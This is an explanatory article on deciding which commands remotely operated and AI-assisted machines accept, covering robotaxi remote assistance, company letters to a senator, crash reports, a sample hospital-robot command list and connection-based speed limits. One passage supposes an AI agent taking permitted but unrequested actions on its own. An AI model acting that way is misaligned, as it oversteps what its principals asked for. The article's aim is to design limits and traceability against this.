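# Deciding what a remotely operated or AI-assisted machine is allowed to do

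## Remote operators, AI assistance and what a permission is

A remotely operated machine is one that a person controls from somewhere else, using an operator's station connected to the machine by radio or the internet. In recent years, software on the machine has taken over more of the control. A robotaxi drives itself nearly all the time and sends a request to a person in an office when roadworks block the lane. A home robot may cross the hall on its own, but someone in another city may guide its hand into the dishwasher. Some surgical robots also divide the work between software and a person, as do software agents that book travel or edit files for somebody who is not watching.

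An operator is a human who sends commands or advice from a distance. A hybrid system is a machine or software agent whose behaviour results from both an operator and an AI. Someone must decide which commands a hybrid system accepts, from whom and in what circumstances, and that decision depends on how the operator and the AI divide the work.

### Forms of control

Roboticists usually classify remote control by how much the machine adds to or removes from the operator's commands. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ground robots that people steer over rough terrain, describes four forms.

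Direct control is the simplest form of remote operation. The operator sends speed and steering commands, and the machine carries them out and sends back sensor data. If someone steers a radio-controlled toy car towards a wall, for example, it hits the wall. The operator's screen may highlight hazards, but this does not constrain the command.

In safeguarded control, the operator still steers, but software on the machine checks each command against the machine's own sensors and blocks dangerous ones. For example, a hobby drone with obstacle sensors hovers in front of a tree no matter how hard the pilot pushes the stick. It does not work out where the pilot wanted to go or find a way around the tree. It is less clear whether the operator can override a blocked command. Feng and colleagues write that this depends on the implementation, but a few lines later they call the same safety boundaries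 non-overridable.

In shared control, the operator and the software both contribute to the motion. For example, the operator pushes a joystick to move a robot's arm towards a mug, and the software corrects the path and closes the fingers round the handle. The drawback is that the software can override a reasonable command, and Feng and colleagues expect such overrides to reduce trust and make collaboration worse.

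Under supervised autonomy, the operator only sets goals and handles exceptions. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner selects "kitchen" on a phone at work and hears nothing more until the robot gets stuck.

Feng and colleagues treat these as points on a continuum, and real systems mix them. The home robot that crossed the hall under supervised autonomy may pick up a wine glass under direct control ten seconds later. A permission has to specify who is moving the robot at any given moment, which a rule about the machine as a whole ("this robot is autonomous") doesn't do.

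### Remote assistance and remote driving

Road vehicles have their own vocabulary, which draws a different distinction. The reference text is SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. *J3016* separates remote driving from remote assistance by who performs the "dynamic driving task", which is the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it. In remote driving, a person elsewhere performs some or all of that task and can overrule the automated system on steering and speed. In remote assistance, the automated system performs all of it, and the person supplies information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage.

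SAE gives two examples of assistance. In the first, a vehicle stops at unannounced roadworks, and an assistant draws a new path around them, which the vehicle then drives. In the second, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. Choosing the destination or the departure time is a separate job, called dispatch, even when the same person does both jobs.

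The same manoeuvre can count as remote driving or remote assistance, depending on whether the human or the vehicle does the driving. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the committee behind the standard gives the example of a vehicle that has to pass something. If a remote human drives it past, that is remote driving, and the vehicle counts as Level 3, where the automation relies on a person ready to take over. If the human sends instructions and the vehicle does the passing, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle counts as Level 4, where the automation can bring it to a stable stop without help.

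A person can be a remote driver without steering. In another of SAE's examples, a driver gets out beside a parking space and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. She is a remote driver because she watches for hazards, such as a dog wandering into the car's path, and stops the car by letting go of the button.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, tried to clear up the remaining confusion with a best practice document, AVSC (2023), which describes remote assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle". The consortium's director, Darcyne Foldenauer, gives an example in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Fresh lane markings at a construction site lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle may not normally drive, so it requests confirmation, and the assistant looks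 at the camera images and approves. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, adds in the same article that the vehicle, not the assistant, is responsible for all safety-critical functions. He worries about a vehicle that fails to call for help and keeps driving in a situation it can't interpret.

This divides responsibility clearly, but it is less convincing as an account of what causes what. In the bag example, the vehicle stopped because its own software judged the object too large, and it moved because a person said so. If there is a brick in the bag, the assistant's mistake helped to cause the damage, whatever the document assigns to the vehicle. *Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* (2021) has the same difficulty with its definitions. Classifying objects is part of the driving task, which the automated system must perform itself, so strictly an assistant cannot supply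 a classification. The taxonomy calls the matter unclear but still places such systems in Levels 4 and 5. A list of commands handles the problem better than a definition can, because "proceed" and "that object is a bag" are different messages and a designer can accept one without the other.

The line also differs between jurisdictions. In the British vocabulary of BSI (2023), a person beyond line of sight who watches the road, ready to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention, is already driving remotely. Under SAE's text, a person standing by for a Level 3 vehicle becomes a remote driver only on taking over, and line of sight makes no difference, which is why the woman with the key fob qualifies. At the United Nations, a working group on automated driving could not agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and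 interpretation document* would replace the admission of disagreement with a clarification that the two terms were never intended to differ. Because these definitions vary, it is safer to write a permission for named commands than for "remote assistants".

### The parties

Suppose a home robot helps a woman in her eighties with the housework. The operator sits in a call centre. The AI runs on the robot and may also suggest actions on the operator's screen. The operator's employer hires, trains and schedules the people who answer the robot's requests. The machine's owner may be the woman, her son, or a care company that leases it out. The people on site are the woman, a visiting grandchild and a plumber. They may not have signed anything. A regulator decides what the employer must prove before the service starts.

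One person can hold several of these positions, and the duties of one position can be divided between people. SAE separates the remote driver, the remote assistant and the dispatcher, but allows the same person to take on those roles one after another during a trip. DGITM's *Remote intervention* (2024), a document from the French transport ministry, says that French rules separate the operator who carries out a remote intervention from a supervisor who checks that the operator follows the procedures. The operator also needs authorisation and a driving licence for the category of vehicle involved.

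People on site can affect the machine without being operators. SAE's example is a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign. The automated vehicle may respond, but the officer is not driving it. Regulators are still studying these influences, and Australia's National Transport Commission (NTC) has consulted on which parties influence the safety of remote operations.

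The computer security concept of a "principal" is useful for the machine's own record-keeping. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the word for the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and which is therefore the "unit of accountability". A principal can be a person or a group whose members share one identity. Shared identities are risky in hybrid systems. If three operators share a login, or if the AI sends its commands under the operator's name, the records will show that the robot opened the medicine cabinet but not who caused it.

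### Why one fixed list is not enough

The obvious way to limit a machine is to list what it may do and block everything else. This works tolerably for a factory arm that one trained person runs all shift, but badly when requests go to whoever is free and a robot may have had three operators within an hour, with an AI controlling it between them.

Data from Vay, a company whose staff drive car-sharing vehicles remotely, show how much the remote driver matters. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, studied 25 trainees in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. Every car had a safety driver on board. Over about 14,300 km, the safety drivers took over 183 times because the remote driver had made a mistake or failed to react, roughly once every 78 km. Interventions were most frequent during a trainee's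 first 200 km and fell with experience. Typical errors included braking late for traffic signs and being impatient with other road users.

The operating limits (streets of up to 35 mph, daylight, no rain) did not change with the trainee, so the same command carried a different risk depending on who sent it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Hans works for Vay and because trainees who struggled may have dropped out early, which would make the improvement look steeper than any one person's learning. The direction is hard to doubt, though. A single list of permissions would be either too loose for beginners or too strict for experienced drivers. The industry has begun to treat qualification as a subject in its own right, and AVSC (2026) published a best practice on training and assessing remote assistants in August.

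Permission depends on authority as well as skill, and two equally competent people can have different authority. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for her flights. The reservation agent could surely print the list too, but the airline might withhold that permission so that a request from the police goes to the right level of management.

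### Permission, default denial and least privilege

A permission is a rule that lets a given operator issue a given command under given conditions. It must specify all three. "Operators may open doors" leaves out the conditions, and "doors may open in daytime" leaves out the operator.

Let *o* be the operator, *s* the current situation (place, time, speed, state of the connection) and *P(o, s)* the set of commands that *o* may issue in *s*. The machine accepts a command *c* only if *c* belongs to *P(o, s)*. A fixed list is the special case in which *P* is the same for every *o* and *s*.

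Default denial means that *P(o, s)* starts out empty and contains a command only if someone wrote a rule adding it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the principle to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, an operator soon runs into the refusal and complains. But if the designer works from a list of prohibitions and forgets one, the machine accepts the command, and nobody may notice until it does harm. Designers of a large system will always have thought too little about some of the objects in it, so the default should be one where their oversights lead to refusals.

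That argument needs an amendment for machines that move. A car that stops accepting commands at 30 mph keeps moving, and braking hard is not automatically the safe choice. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under that study's assumptions, the strategy was unsafe. A physical machine therefore needs a planned action for each denial and, as a last resort, a minimal risk condition that it can reach by itself. For vehicles, SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Brettin and colleagues distinguish it from a safe state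 because the risk that remains after the stop may still exceed the accepted threshold.

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every user and every program should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The assistant who identifies the empty bag needs the camera view and the command to proceed, but not control of the steering. The AI's privileges should be limited in the same way. This limits the damage from an error and shortens the investigation afterwards. If only two principals could have opened the medicine cabinet, investigators need to examine only those two.

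Because operators change, the machine also has to check the operator's authority at the right moment. Saltzer and Schroeder ask for a check on every access, and distrust designs that save time by remembering an earlier answer, because the authority behind it may have changed since. A robot that verifies the operator only at the start of an hour-long session has this weakness. They also point out that when an owner withdraws access while somebody is using it, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may do serious damage. This problem is more serious for a robot than for files, because the robot may be holding a pan of hot soup when its operator's authority runs out. Somebody must decide beforehand what the robot should do in that case.

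### What it can do, what it may do, what somebody asked

When people talk about what a machine is "able" to do, they often confuse three things: what it can physically do, what the rules allow it to do, and what somebody asked it to do.

Suppose a home robot can open the bedroom door but isn't allowed to while the resident is asleep. If the operator tells it to open the door then, the software should block the command. If the operator tells it to lift a wardrobe, the rules may allow it to move furniture, but the robot will fail because it can't lift the weight. It is easier to miss the case where the robot can run the washing machine and the rules allow it, but nobody asked. This rarely happens with a toy car, which does nothing until somebody moves the stick. An AI that picks its own intermediate steps can take permitted but unrequested actions several times an hour, and a permission check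 alone won't stop any of them. The system's designer also needs a way to trace each action back to a request.

Feng and colleagues ask whether terrain is feasible for the robot and whether crossing it is acceptable to the operator, given that person's intentions and tolerance for risk. When the answer to both is yes, the crossing should go smoothly. But these two questions show how easily permission can be left out, because a robot may be able to drive across a neighbour's flowerbed, and its operator may be willing to let it, without the neighbour's permission.

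### The order of the work

The first step is to list the commands, so that under default denial it is clear what can be granted or withheld. The next is to set limits on place, time, speed and connection, because these apply to every operator and settle many cases without considering individuals. The remaining commands can then be granted to particular operators according to their training and authority.

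Limiting what the AI may do is a separate step. It may act for the resident, her son and the care company in the same afternoon, but it should not end up with their combined permissions. The machine itself should enforce permissions, so that enforcement still works after the connection drops. Once the machine can block commands, somebody has to decide who may refuse a command, who may overrule a refusal, and what happens in the meantime. The next step is to design the records, which have to include refusals and overrides as well as the machine's movements. The last step is to test the finished design, after which people usually have to go back to the list of commands.

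## Listing the commands the system will accept

A command list sets out everything an operator can make the machine do remotely. Under default denial, the machine rejects any message that isn't on the list, even if it is harmless.

An entry needs more than a name, because "move forward" on its own would let an operator send a car through a junction. A usable entry limits the parameters (at most two metres, at most 2 mph) and states the precondition (the car is standing still with its doors shut). It also describes the effect: the car rolls forward, stops after two metres and stays there, even if the connection drops halfway. The description should specify whether the car may stop early when its own sensors detect something in the way.

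Limiting each command doesn't limit what a series of them can do. An operator who can send the two-metre move fifty times can drive the car a hundred metres, so the entry also needs a limit on repetition. Parameters that accept free text are a worse problem. If a software agent accepts "run the following program" with any program as the parameter, that one entry allows everything the designer meant to exclude.

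The list also has to cover commands that don't move the machine. Restarting the software, unlocking a door and switching on a microphone all affect people. If an engineer left a maintenance command enabled for the workshop, an operator in another city may be able to use it.

### What seven companies told a senator

The best public material on real command lists comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies with self-driving vehicles: Aurora (which runs trucks), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Aurora and Waymo replied on 17 February, Tesla on 26 March and the other four on 3 March. The senator's website has all seven letters in one file, including Aurora's, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). His staff asked follow-up questions and reported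 their findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey).

The letters are the companies' own accounts, and the inquiry included no independent test of the vehicles. The companies also have a reason to play down what operators do. Futurism reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told *Wired* that openness about remote assistance would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are". Waymo cites a 2025 outside audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which examined whether the work of Waymo's operators counts as remote assistance, but the description of the audit is also Waymo's. No letter contains a complete command list, and Waymo withheld its "specific system boundaries" as confidential.

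### Sorting commands by authority

The letters do contain enough to sort commands by how much of the decision each one gives to the operator.

Operators have the least authority when they only answer questions. They supply a fact, and the software decides what to do about it. Waymo's simplest requests are to check whether anyone is in the car or whether it is clean. Zoox's operators may help by assessing the scene.

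Some systems let an operator approve a plan that the machine proposes. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends the operator information about the situation and a proposed plan. May Mobility's operators can approve choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour, so their approval may allow a manoeuvre that the vehicle would not have made alone.

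An operator who suggests a path chooses where the machine should go, while the machine still does the driving. Motional gives the example of two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. Waymo's letter describes a video in which the car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the operator proposes that it merge again, and it does.

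With a discrete command, such as unlocking a door or moving half a metre, the operator picks the action and the machine performs it once. Direct control carries the most authority.

This order ranks authority, which doesn't always correspond to danger. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency for transport accidents, into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from an operator. If Waymo's description of its system is right, no operator could have steered the car past the bus, but incorrect information was enough to make the car pass it.

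All seven companies told the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. This is easier to believe when an operator suggests a path than when an operator answers a question. The car can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect, and wait if a cyclist is in the way. But if it sends a question because its sensors couldn't settle the matter, it has little to check the answer against. A designer should therefore record, beside each command, what the machine can verify itself. When the car asks about a school bus, for example, the designer might accept "children are still boarding" from any one operator but require two to agree that "boarding has finished".

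### Leaving steering and braking off the list

May Mobility, Motional and Aurora all say their operators have no access to steering or braking. At May Mobility this includes the drive-by-wire systems, the electronics that turn commands into movements of the wheels and brakes. Motional says its software cannot give a remote operator authority to drive. Interiano argues that because Aurora's trucks accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration commands, an intruder can't use them either. An intruder with an operator's password might still send bad advice, which the truck's software would have to catch. May Mobility also says its system blocks expired commands. This protects against a sensible "proceed" that arrives after the situation has changed.

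General descriptions can obscure individual commands. Motional describes its operators' input as high-level guidance, mainly approvals and suggested paths. It also says an operator may direct the car to move or stop, for example at an emergency scene. Although the car's software carries out the manoeuvre, "stop" is closer to a discrete command than to advice, so a command list would need a separate entry for it.

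Tesla's operators have a wider choice of commands. The company's letter to a senator lists short, low-speed nudges forward or backward, locking and unlocking the doors, rebooting systems, and changing the destination or a waypoint. It introduces these with "such as", which is acceptable in a letter, but a command list must be complete because the machine has to refuse anything left out. The letter also gives no figures for the speed or distance of a nudge.

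Tesla also allows direct control once the operator has exhausted every other intervention. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. In a separate answer on cybersecurity, Tesla adds that direct input starts only from a standstill and after checks of the connection quality and the vehicle's health. Tesla says it has this command so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee.

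Someone turning this into a list entry would have to decide how to treat a car rolling at 1 mph, which satisfies the 2 mph condition but not the standstill rule. They would also have to name the interventions covered by "every other intervention" and define when each has failed, because software can't enforce that condition otherwise.

Crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, give some idea of what a speed cap achieves. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* describes two crashes in Austin. In July 2025 a remote operator took over a stopped car, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026 an operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that in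 May an operator was helping a car out of a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* adds two crashes from August, one into a parked SUV in Dallas at about 0.4 mph and the other into a dumpster in Austin at about 1 mph.

All five crashes happened at speeds under the 10 mph cap, and four caused only property damage. The cap limits how hard a car hits something, but it doesn't stop an operator from steering towards a fence. Tesla described its conditions in March 2026, so they may not have applied to the two earlier crashes.

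Nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often remote takeovers end in a crash, because the company doesn't disclose how often operators take over. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but interventions that ended safely wouldn't normally appear there. The newsletter writer Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts five crashes with a remote driver among Tesla's 43 robotaxi reports, and none among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. These counts are one person's reading of the companies' own narratives, and the reports don't show how often Waymo or Zoox cars got stuck and stayed there. Still, the difference is what one would expect if Waymo and Zoox leave direct control off the list of commands their cars accept.

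### Waymo's 2 mph tool

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post that accompanied its letter, describes operators who respond to the car's requests with advice that its software can use or reject. The letter mentions a tool that fits this description less easily. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, an operator could prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo reserves the tool for specially trained members of its US-based Event Response Team, who also deal with collisions and the police, and says that nobody has used it outside training.

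Under SAE's definitions, whether this is advice depends on who performs the driving task while the car is moving. The fixed speed and angles support Waymo's view, since the operator can't correct the car's course as a remote driver would. However, the operator decides whether and when the car moves. SAE's woman with the key fob doesn't steer either, but she counts as a remote driver because she is the one watching for hazards.

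The tool is remote assistance with an unusually specific suggestion if Waymo's software keeps checking for obstacles during the movement and can refuse or interrupt it. If only the operator is watching, the operator is driving, even at low speed. Waymo writes in general terms that its software rejects unsafe path suggestions, but doesn't state whether this applies to the tool.

A designer can write a good entry for the tool without deciding what to call it. Waymo's description already includes a speed, a precondition, an intended effect and a restricted group of operators, and lacks only a figure for the "short distance". Electrek thinks this description matches the Houston case almost exactly. The speed was the same, so a 2 mph limit would not have prevented the damage to the bumper. The precondition might have, because it requires a high-speed road with a shoulder and the Houston case happened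 on a dead-end residential road.

Waymo's cars now rarely meet that precondition. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* reports that California banned them from its freeways in November 2026 and that Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide. The command may still exist in the software, but the limit on where the cars can drive makes it mostly unavailable.

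### Narrow lists and stranded machines

A narrow list of commands leaves fewer ways to do harm. Neither an operator nor an intruder can misuse a command that doesn't exist, and nobody has to test it. Narrow commands also take less of an operator's time. Waymo has about 70 operators on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is possible because most requests take seconds, whereas an operator steering one car remotely can't look after another.

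A machine that nobody can move may be dangerous where it stands, which is an argument for letting operators control it directly. On 17 November 2026 a driverless Waymo became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego and, with the crossing gates down, reversed through a gate arm to get clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks and reversed*. No train was reported to have hit it. During a major power cut in San Francisco in 2025, driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of junctions, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. These cases show the hazard but are weak evidence for direct control, because the San Diego car got off the tracks by itself, and an operator who can drive only one car at a time would be slow to clear many stranded cars across a city.

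A passenger's video comes closer to showing the drawback of a narrow list. In Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot*, a car stops halfway through a three-point turn, apparently because of chains hanging from a height barrier, and is left sideways across a two-lane road. Waymo's representative tells the passenger that the car is "not taking my suggestion" and that he will bring in another specialist. The outlet could not independently verify the story. If it is accurate, the car's ability to reject suggestions, which protects a cyclist from a bad one, also left it blocking the road with a passenger inside.

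In such a situation, Tesla lets the operator drive. Motional leaves the car in its minimal risk condition and may send staff to it. That policy probably causes Motional little trouble at present, because the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that its vehicles typically operate with a person supervising on board. It would cause problems sooner for a company with empty cars and no staff nearby.

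How broad the list should be depends largely on where the machine has stopped and how long somebody would need to reach it. Waiting half an hour in a car park is annoying, but even half a minute on a railway crossing may be too long. A designer can allow different commands in different places. The list could omit direct control and still include one bounded command for leaving a crossing, accepted only when the car is on one.

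A command can also become less necessary. Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, and that the share is now about 6%, after its cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding things. The total number of requests may not have fallen, but a change that large would be a good reason to review which commands operators still need.

### A hospital errand robot

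We can write out a whole list of commands for an invented robot. It is a cabinet on wheels, about a metre long, that carries medicine, samples and linen around a large hospital. Its operators sit in an office across town. It has cameras, a speaker, a microphone, a locked drawer and a radio link to the hospital's automatic doors, but no arm.

The robot has three control modes. In assistance mode it drives itself and the operator answers questions, approves plans or suggests where to go. In step mode it stands still and carries out one command at a time. In direct mode the operator steers.

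| Command | Permitted values | Precondition | Effect | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer | One of the answers on the screen, or "cannot tell" | The robot's question is less than 20 seconds old | The robot updates its map of the scene and plans again | Assistance |
| 2. Approve plan | Yes or no | The robot is standing still and its plan is on the screen | After a yes, the robot carries out the plan unless it detects an obstacle | Assistance |
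| 3. Suggest path | Up to five points within 10 m, all in mapped corridors | The robot is standing still | The robot follows the path as far as it is clear | Assistance |
| 4. Change destination | One of 40 delivery points | The drawer is locked | The robot plans a new trip | Assistance |
| 5. Talk | Up to two minutes | A light on the robot shows that the microphone is on | The operator and people nearby can hear each other | All |
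| 6. Open door | One automatic door, for 15 seconds | The robot is standing still within 2 m of the door | The door opens, for the robot and for anyone else | Step |
| 7. Unlock drawer | 30 seconds | The robot is at its destination and a staff member has shown a badge | Anyone nearby can take the contents | Step |
| 8. Nudge | Up to 0.5 m forward or back at up to 0.2 m/s, three times in ten minutes | The robot is standing still and detects no obstacle | The robot moves once and stops | Step |
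| 9. Drive | Up to 0.3 m/s for up to two minutes | Standstill, good connection, healthy systems, and commands 3 and 8 have failed | The robot follows the operator's steering and stops when the operator lets go | Direct |
| 10. Stop | None | None | The robot brakes to a standstill | All |

The entry for the drawer states the effect bluntly because a ward manager needs to know that anyone nearby can take the morphine. "The lock opens" would describe only the mechanism.

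The hospital robot's operators have no command to restart its software, although Tesla's operators have one. A robot that restarted halfway through a lift door would block the lift until the restart finished, and the hospital has technicians in the building who can restart it in person. The designers only have to leave the command off the list to rule out remote restarts.

### How the limits combine

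A command on the list may still be wrong for the place, the operator or the people nearby. The set of commands that the robot will accept at a given moment is

A = C ∩ D ∩ R ∩ P

where C is the command list with all its permitted values, D contains what the domain limits allow in the current place and conditions, R what this operator has a right to issue, and P what the people on site allow. The symbol ∩ means "and", so a command belongs to A only if it belongs to all four sets. A replaces the set written *P(o, s)* earlier, and from here on P stands for the people on site.

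Designers need a rule for when a person has neither agreed to a command nor refused it, as when a patient is asleep. For this robot, P contains the commands that need nobody's consent and those that somebody entitled to decide has agreed to.

Suppose the robot is waiting outside a patient's room at two in the morning. The hospital's quiet hours are in force, so D excludes Talk. The operator started last month and has no right to drive or unlock the drawer, so R excludes both commands. The patient doesn't want her door opening at night, so P excludes Open door. Six of the ten commands remain: Answer, Approve plan, Suggest path, Change destination, Nudge and Stop. Each must still meet its precondition when it arrives.

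The formula combines numerical limits in the same way, so the lowest one applies. If the list allows nudges at up to 0.2 m/s, the ward allows up to 0.15 m/s and the operator's rights allow up to 0.1 m/s, then A contains nudges at up to 0.1 m/s.

Now the safety officer adds a condition E, which excludes nudging on wet floors. The new set is A ∩ E. Everything in A ∩ E is also in A, by the definition of ∩, so

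A ∩ E ⊆ A

and the new set can't contain a command that the old one lacked. The safety officer can add her rule without rereading everybody else's to check that she hasn't permitted something by accident. It also makes no difference which rule the robot checks first.

The set A may still grow when the robot leaves the ward, because D changes even though the rules stay the same. Shrinking A doesn't always make the robot safer, either. A careless condition such as "no commands from new operators at night" would remove Stop, so the hospital should keep Stop in D, R and P at all times.

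Emergency exceptions break the property altogether. Suppose the hospital decides that any operator may drive the robot during a fire alarm. Drive then has to become available although the operator's rights exclude it, which no further ∩ can achieve. The hospital needs the symbol ∪, meaning "or":

A′ = (C ∩ D ∩ R ∩ P) ∪ X

Here X contains the emergency commands, in this case only Drive. During an alarm the new operator has seven commands where she had six. (The last-resort condition in the table is different. It is a precondition of Drive, so it only narrows the use of a command that the operator already has.)

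A year later the hospital installs an MRI scanner, whose magnet can pull in steel equipment, and removes Drive from D in the corridor outside. The rule works until the next fire alarm, when the operator can drive the robot down that corridor because commands in X don't have to pass through D. Anyone who adds a restriction therefore also has to check it against the emergency exception.

One repair is to separate out the limits that no emergency should lift. If H contains only the commands that satisfy those limits, the formula becomes

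A′ = C ∩ H ∩ ((D ∩ R ∩ P) ∪ X)

The hospital moves the MRI rule from D to H, so that it also applies during alarms. Adding a condition to H can only shrink A′, whatever X contains. Emergency commands also have to be on list C, so the exception can't introduce a command that nobody has bounded.

The exception may not be necessary. The hospital worries that a robot will block a doorway while people are trying to get out. The robot is a metre long, and the new operator is already allowed to send three nudges, which will move it a metre and a half.

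## Setting limits of place, speed and connection

In the hospital robot's formula, D contains the commands that the place and the conditions allow. To define D, the hospital has to decide where the robot may go, how fast it may move there and how good its connection has to be. Road vehicles already have detailed rules of this kind, so this section looks at cars first.

### Why remote operation needs its own domain

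For cars, these limits make up the operational design domain, which SAE International defines as the operating conditions that a driving automation system is designed for. They can include weather, geography, time of day and the type of road or traffic. A robotaxi's domain might be city streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph, by day or night, but not in snow. The domain describes what the vehicle can handle, which may be less than its owner wants. If the owner wants to run it in a town with snowy winters, a regulator has to compare the domain with the conditions there.

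An automated car can keep steering when the mobile network fails because its driving software is on board, but a remotely driven car can't. Companies also tend to call an operator just when the software has reached its limits. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car that arrives at roadworks outside its domain. An operator guides it through and then hands back control. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer drive the car, and its software isn't designed to drive there.

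Remote operation can be limited to places with good reception. *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019) lists network requirements for remote driving, including at least 3 Mbit/s for video from the car and a delay of no more than 250 ms. The project's test drives, which covered about 5,200 km, suggested that mobile networks could support remote driving but varied too much for it to be used at all times. Adding a second network provider reduces dropouts but can't guarantee a connection, because car makers don't control the masts or how many people use them.

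### The 2026 proposal

Brettin and colleagues propose a separate domain for remote operation, based on one criterion. An operator may drive or assist a vehicle only where the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. This manoeuvre brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, for example by slowing down, steering on to the hard shoulder and stopping. The vehicle has to take its surroundings into account, so braking blindly in a straight line doesn't qualify, even if the vehicle happens to stop somewhere harmless.

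Suppose a car is driving itself on a dry motorway and can stop safely by itself if a component fails. It then starts to rain, and the software's domain doesn't include heavy rain. Before the car reaches that limit, it can either stop by itself or hand over to a remote operator, provided that the domain for remote operation includes heavy rain. If it fails to notice how heavy the rain has become and drives on, nobody knows whether it could still stop safely after a fault.

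Once the operator has control, the car can return to its own software when the rain eases. If the connection drops, the car performs the manoeuvre. If the rain turns to snow, which neither domain includes, the car has to stop before it leaves the domain for remote operation. A limit can go unnoticed here too, and a human operator might decide to drive on. The car would then seem to work normally until the connection first dropped, when it would do something no designer had specified. Brettin and colleagues consider that risk unreasonable, but leave open whether an emergency, such as a passenger in imminent danger or a natural disaster, could justify it.

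A car near a limit may switch rapidly in and out of its domain, for example when the limit is a delay of 250 ms and the actual delay hovers around that value. A designer can prevent this with two thresholds. Remote driving might end above 250 ms and become available again only after the delay has stayed below 200 ms for ten seconds.

Under the proposal, a company can't use a remote operator to make up for everything the software can't do. Nor can it rely on the automated driving software to stop the car safely in roadworks the software couldn't handle, or on lane-keeping and braking functions meant for a car with a supervising driver. In the proposal's example, the software and the operator can both handle a dry motorway at 80 km/h, only the operator can handle rain, and neither can handle snow. An authority might then permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter.

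The stopping system would be expensive. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that it would amount to a Level 4 system, because nobody is left to take over from it. That will discourage companies that employ remote drivers because they can't build Level 4 automation. The system's task is easier than a full automated driver's, since it only has to find somewhere to stop, not a way through the roadworks. Nobody knows how much easier, because the proposal is a conceptual preprint and hasn't been tested on a vehicle. The system also needs a map of bad stopping places, because it could otherwise stop the car somewhere dangerous, such as on a railway crossing. The lack of a prototype doesn't affect the main argument, which is that a car shouldn't need a connection to stop safely if nobody can guarantee that connection.

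### How delay limits speed

Even a working connection limits how fast a remote driver can safely go. Suppose a child steps into the road. The image takes time to reach the operator's screen, the operator takes time to react, and the command takes time to reach the brakes. If *T* is the round-trip delay (image and command together), *r* the reaction time and *v* the speed, the car travels

d = v(T + r)

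before it starts to brake. At 10 mph, or 4.5 m/s, a round-trip delay of 0.5 s and a reaction time of 1 s add up to 6.7 m. At 80 km/h, the figure is 33 m. Most of that is reaction time, which a driver in the car would need too. The connection adds 11 m of the 33.

The car also needs room to brake. If it slows at a rate *a*, braking takes another v²/2a. An operator who can see a clear distance *S* should therefore drive no faster than

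v = √(a²(T + r)² + 2aS) − a(T + r)

If a machine brakes at 6 m/s², the connection delay is 0.5 s and the operator takes 1 s to react, the machine can travel at up to 43 km/h and still stop within a clear view of 30 m. Cutting the delay to 0.2 s raises this limit only to 47 km/h, but if dirt on the camera shortens the view to 10 m, the limit falls to 19 km/h with the original delay. Rules about connections should therefore cover picture quality as well as delay.

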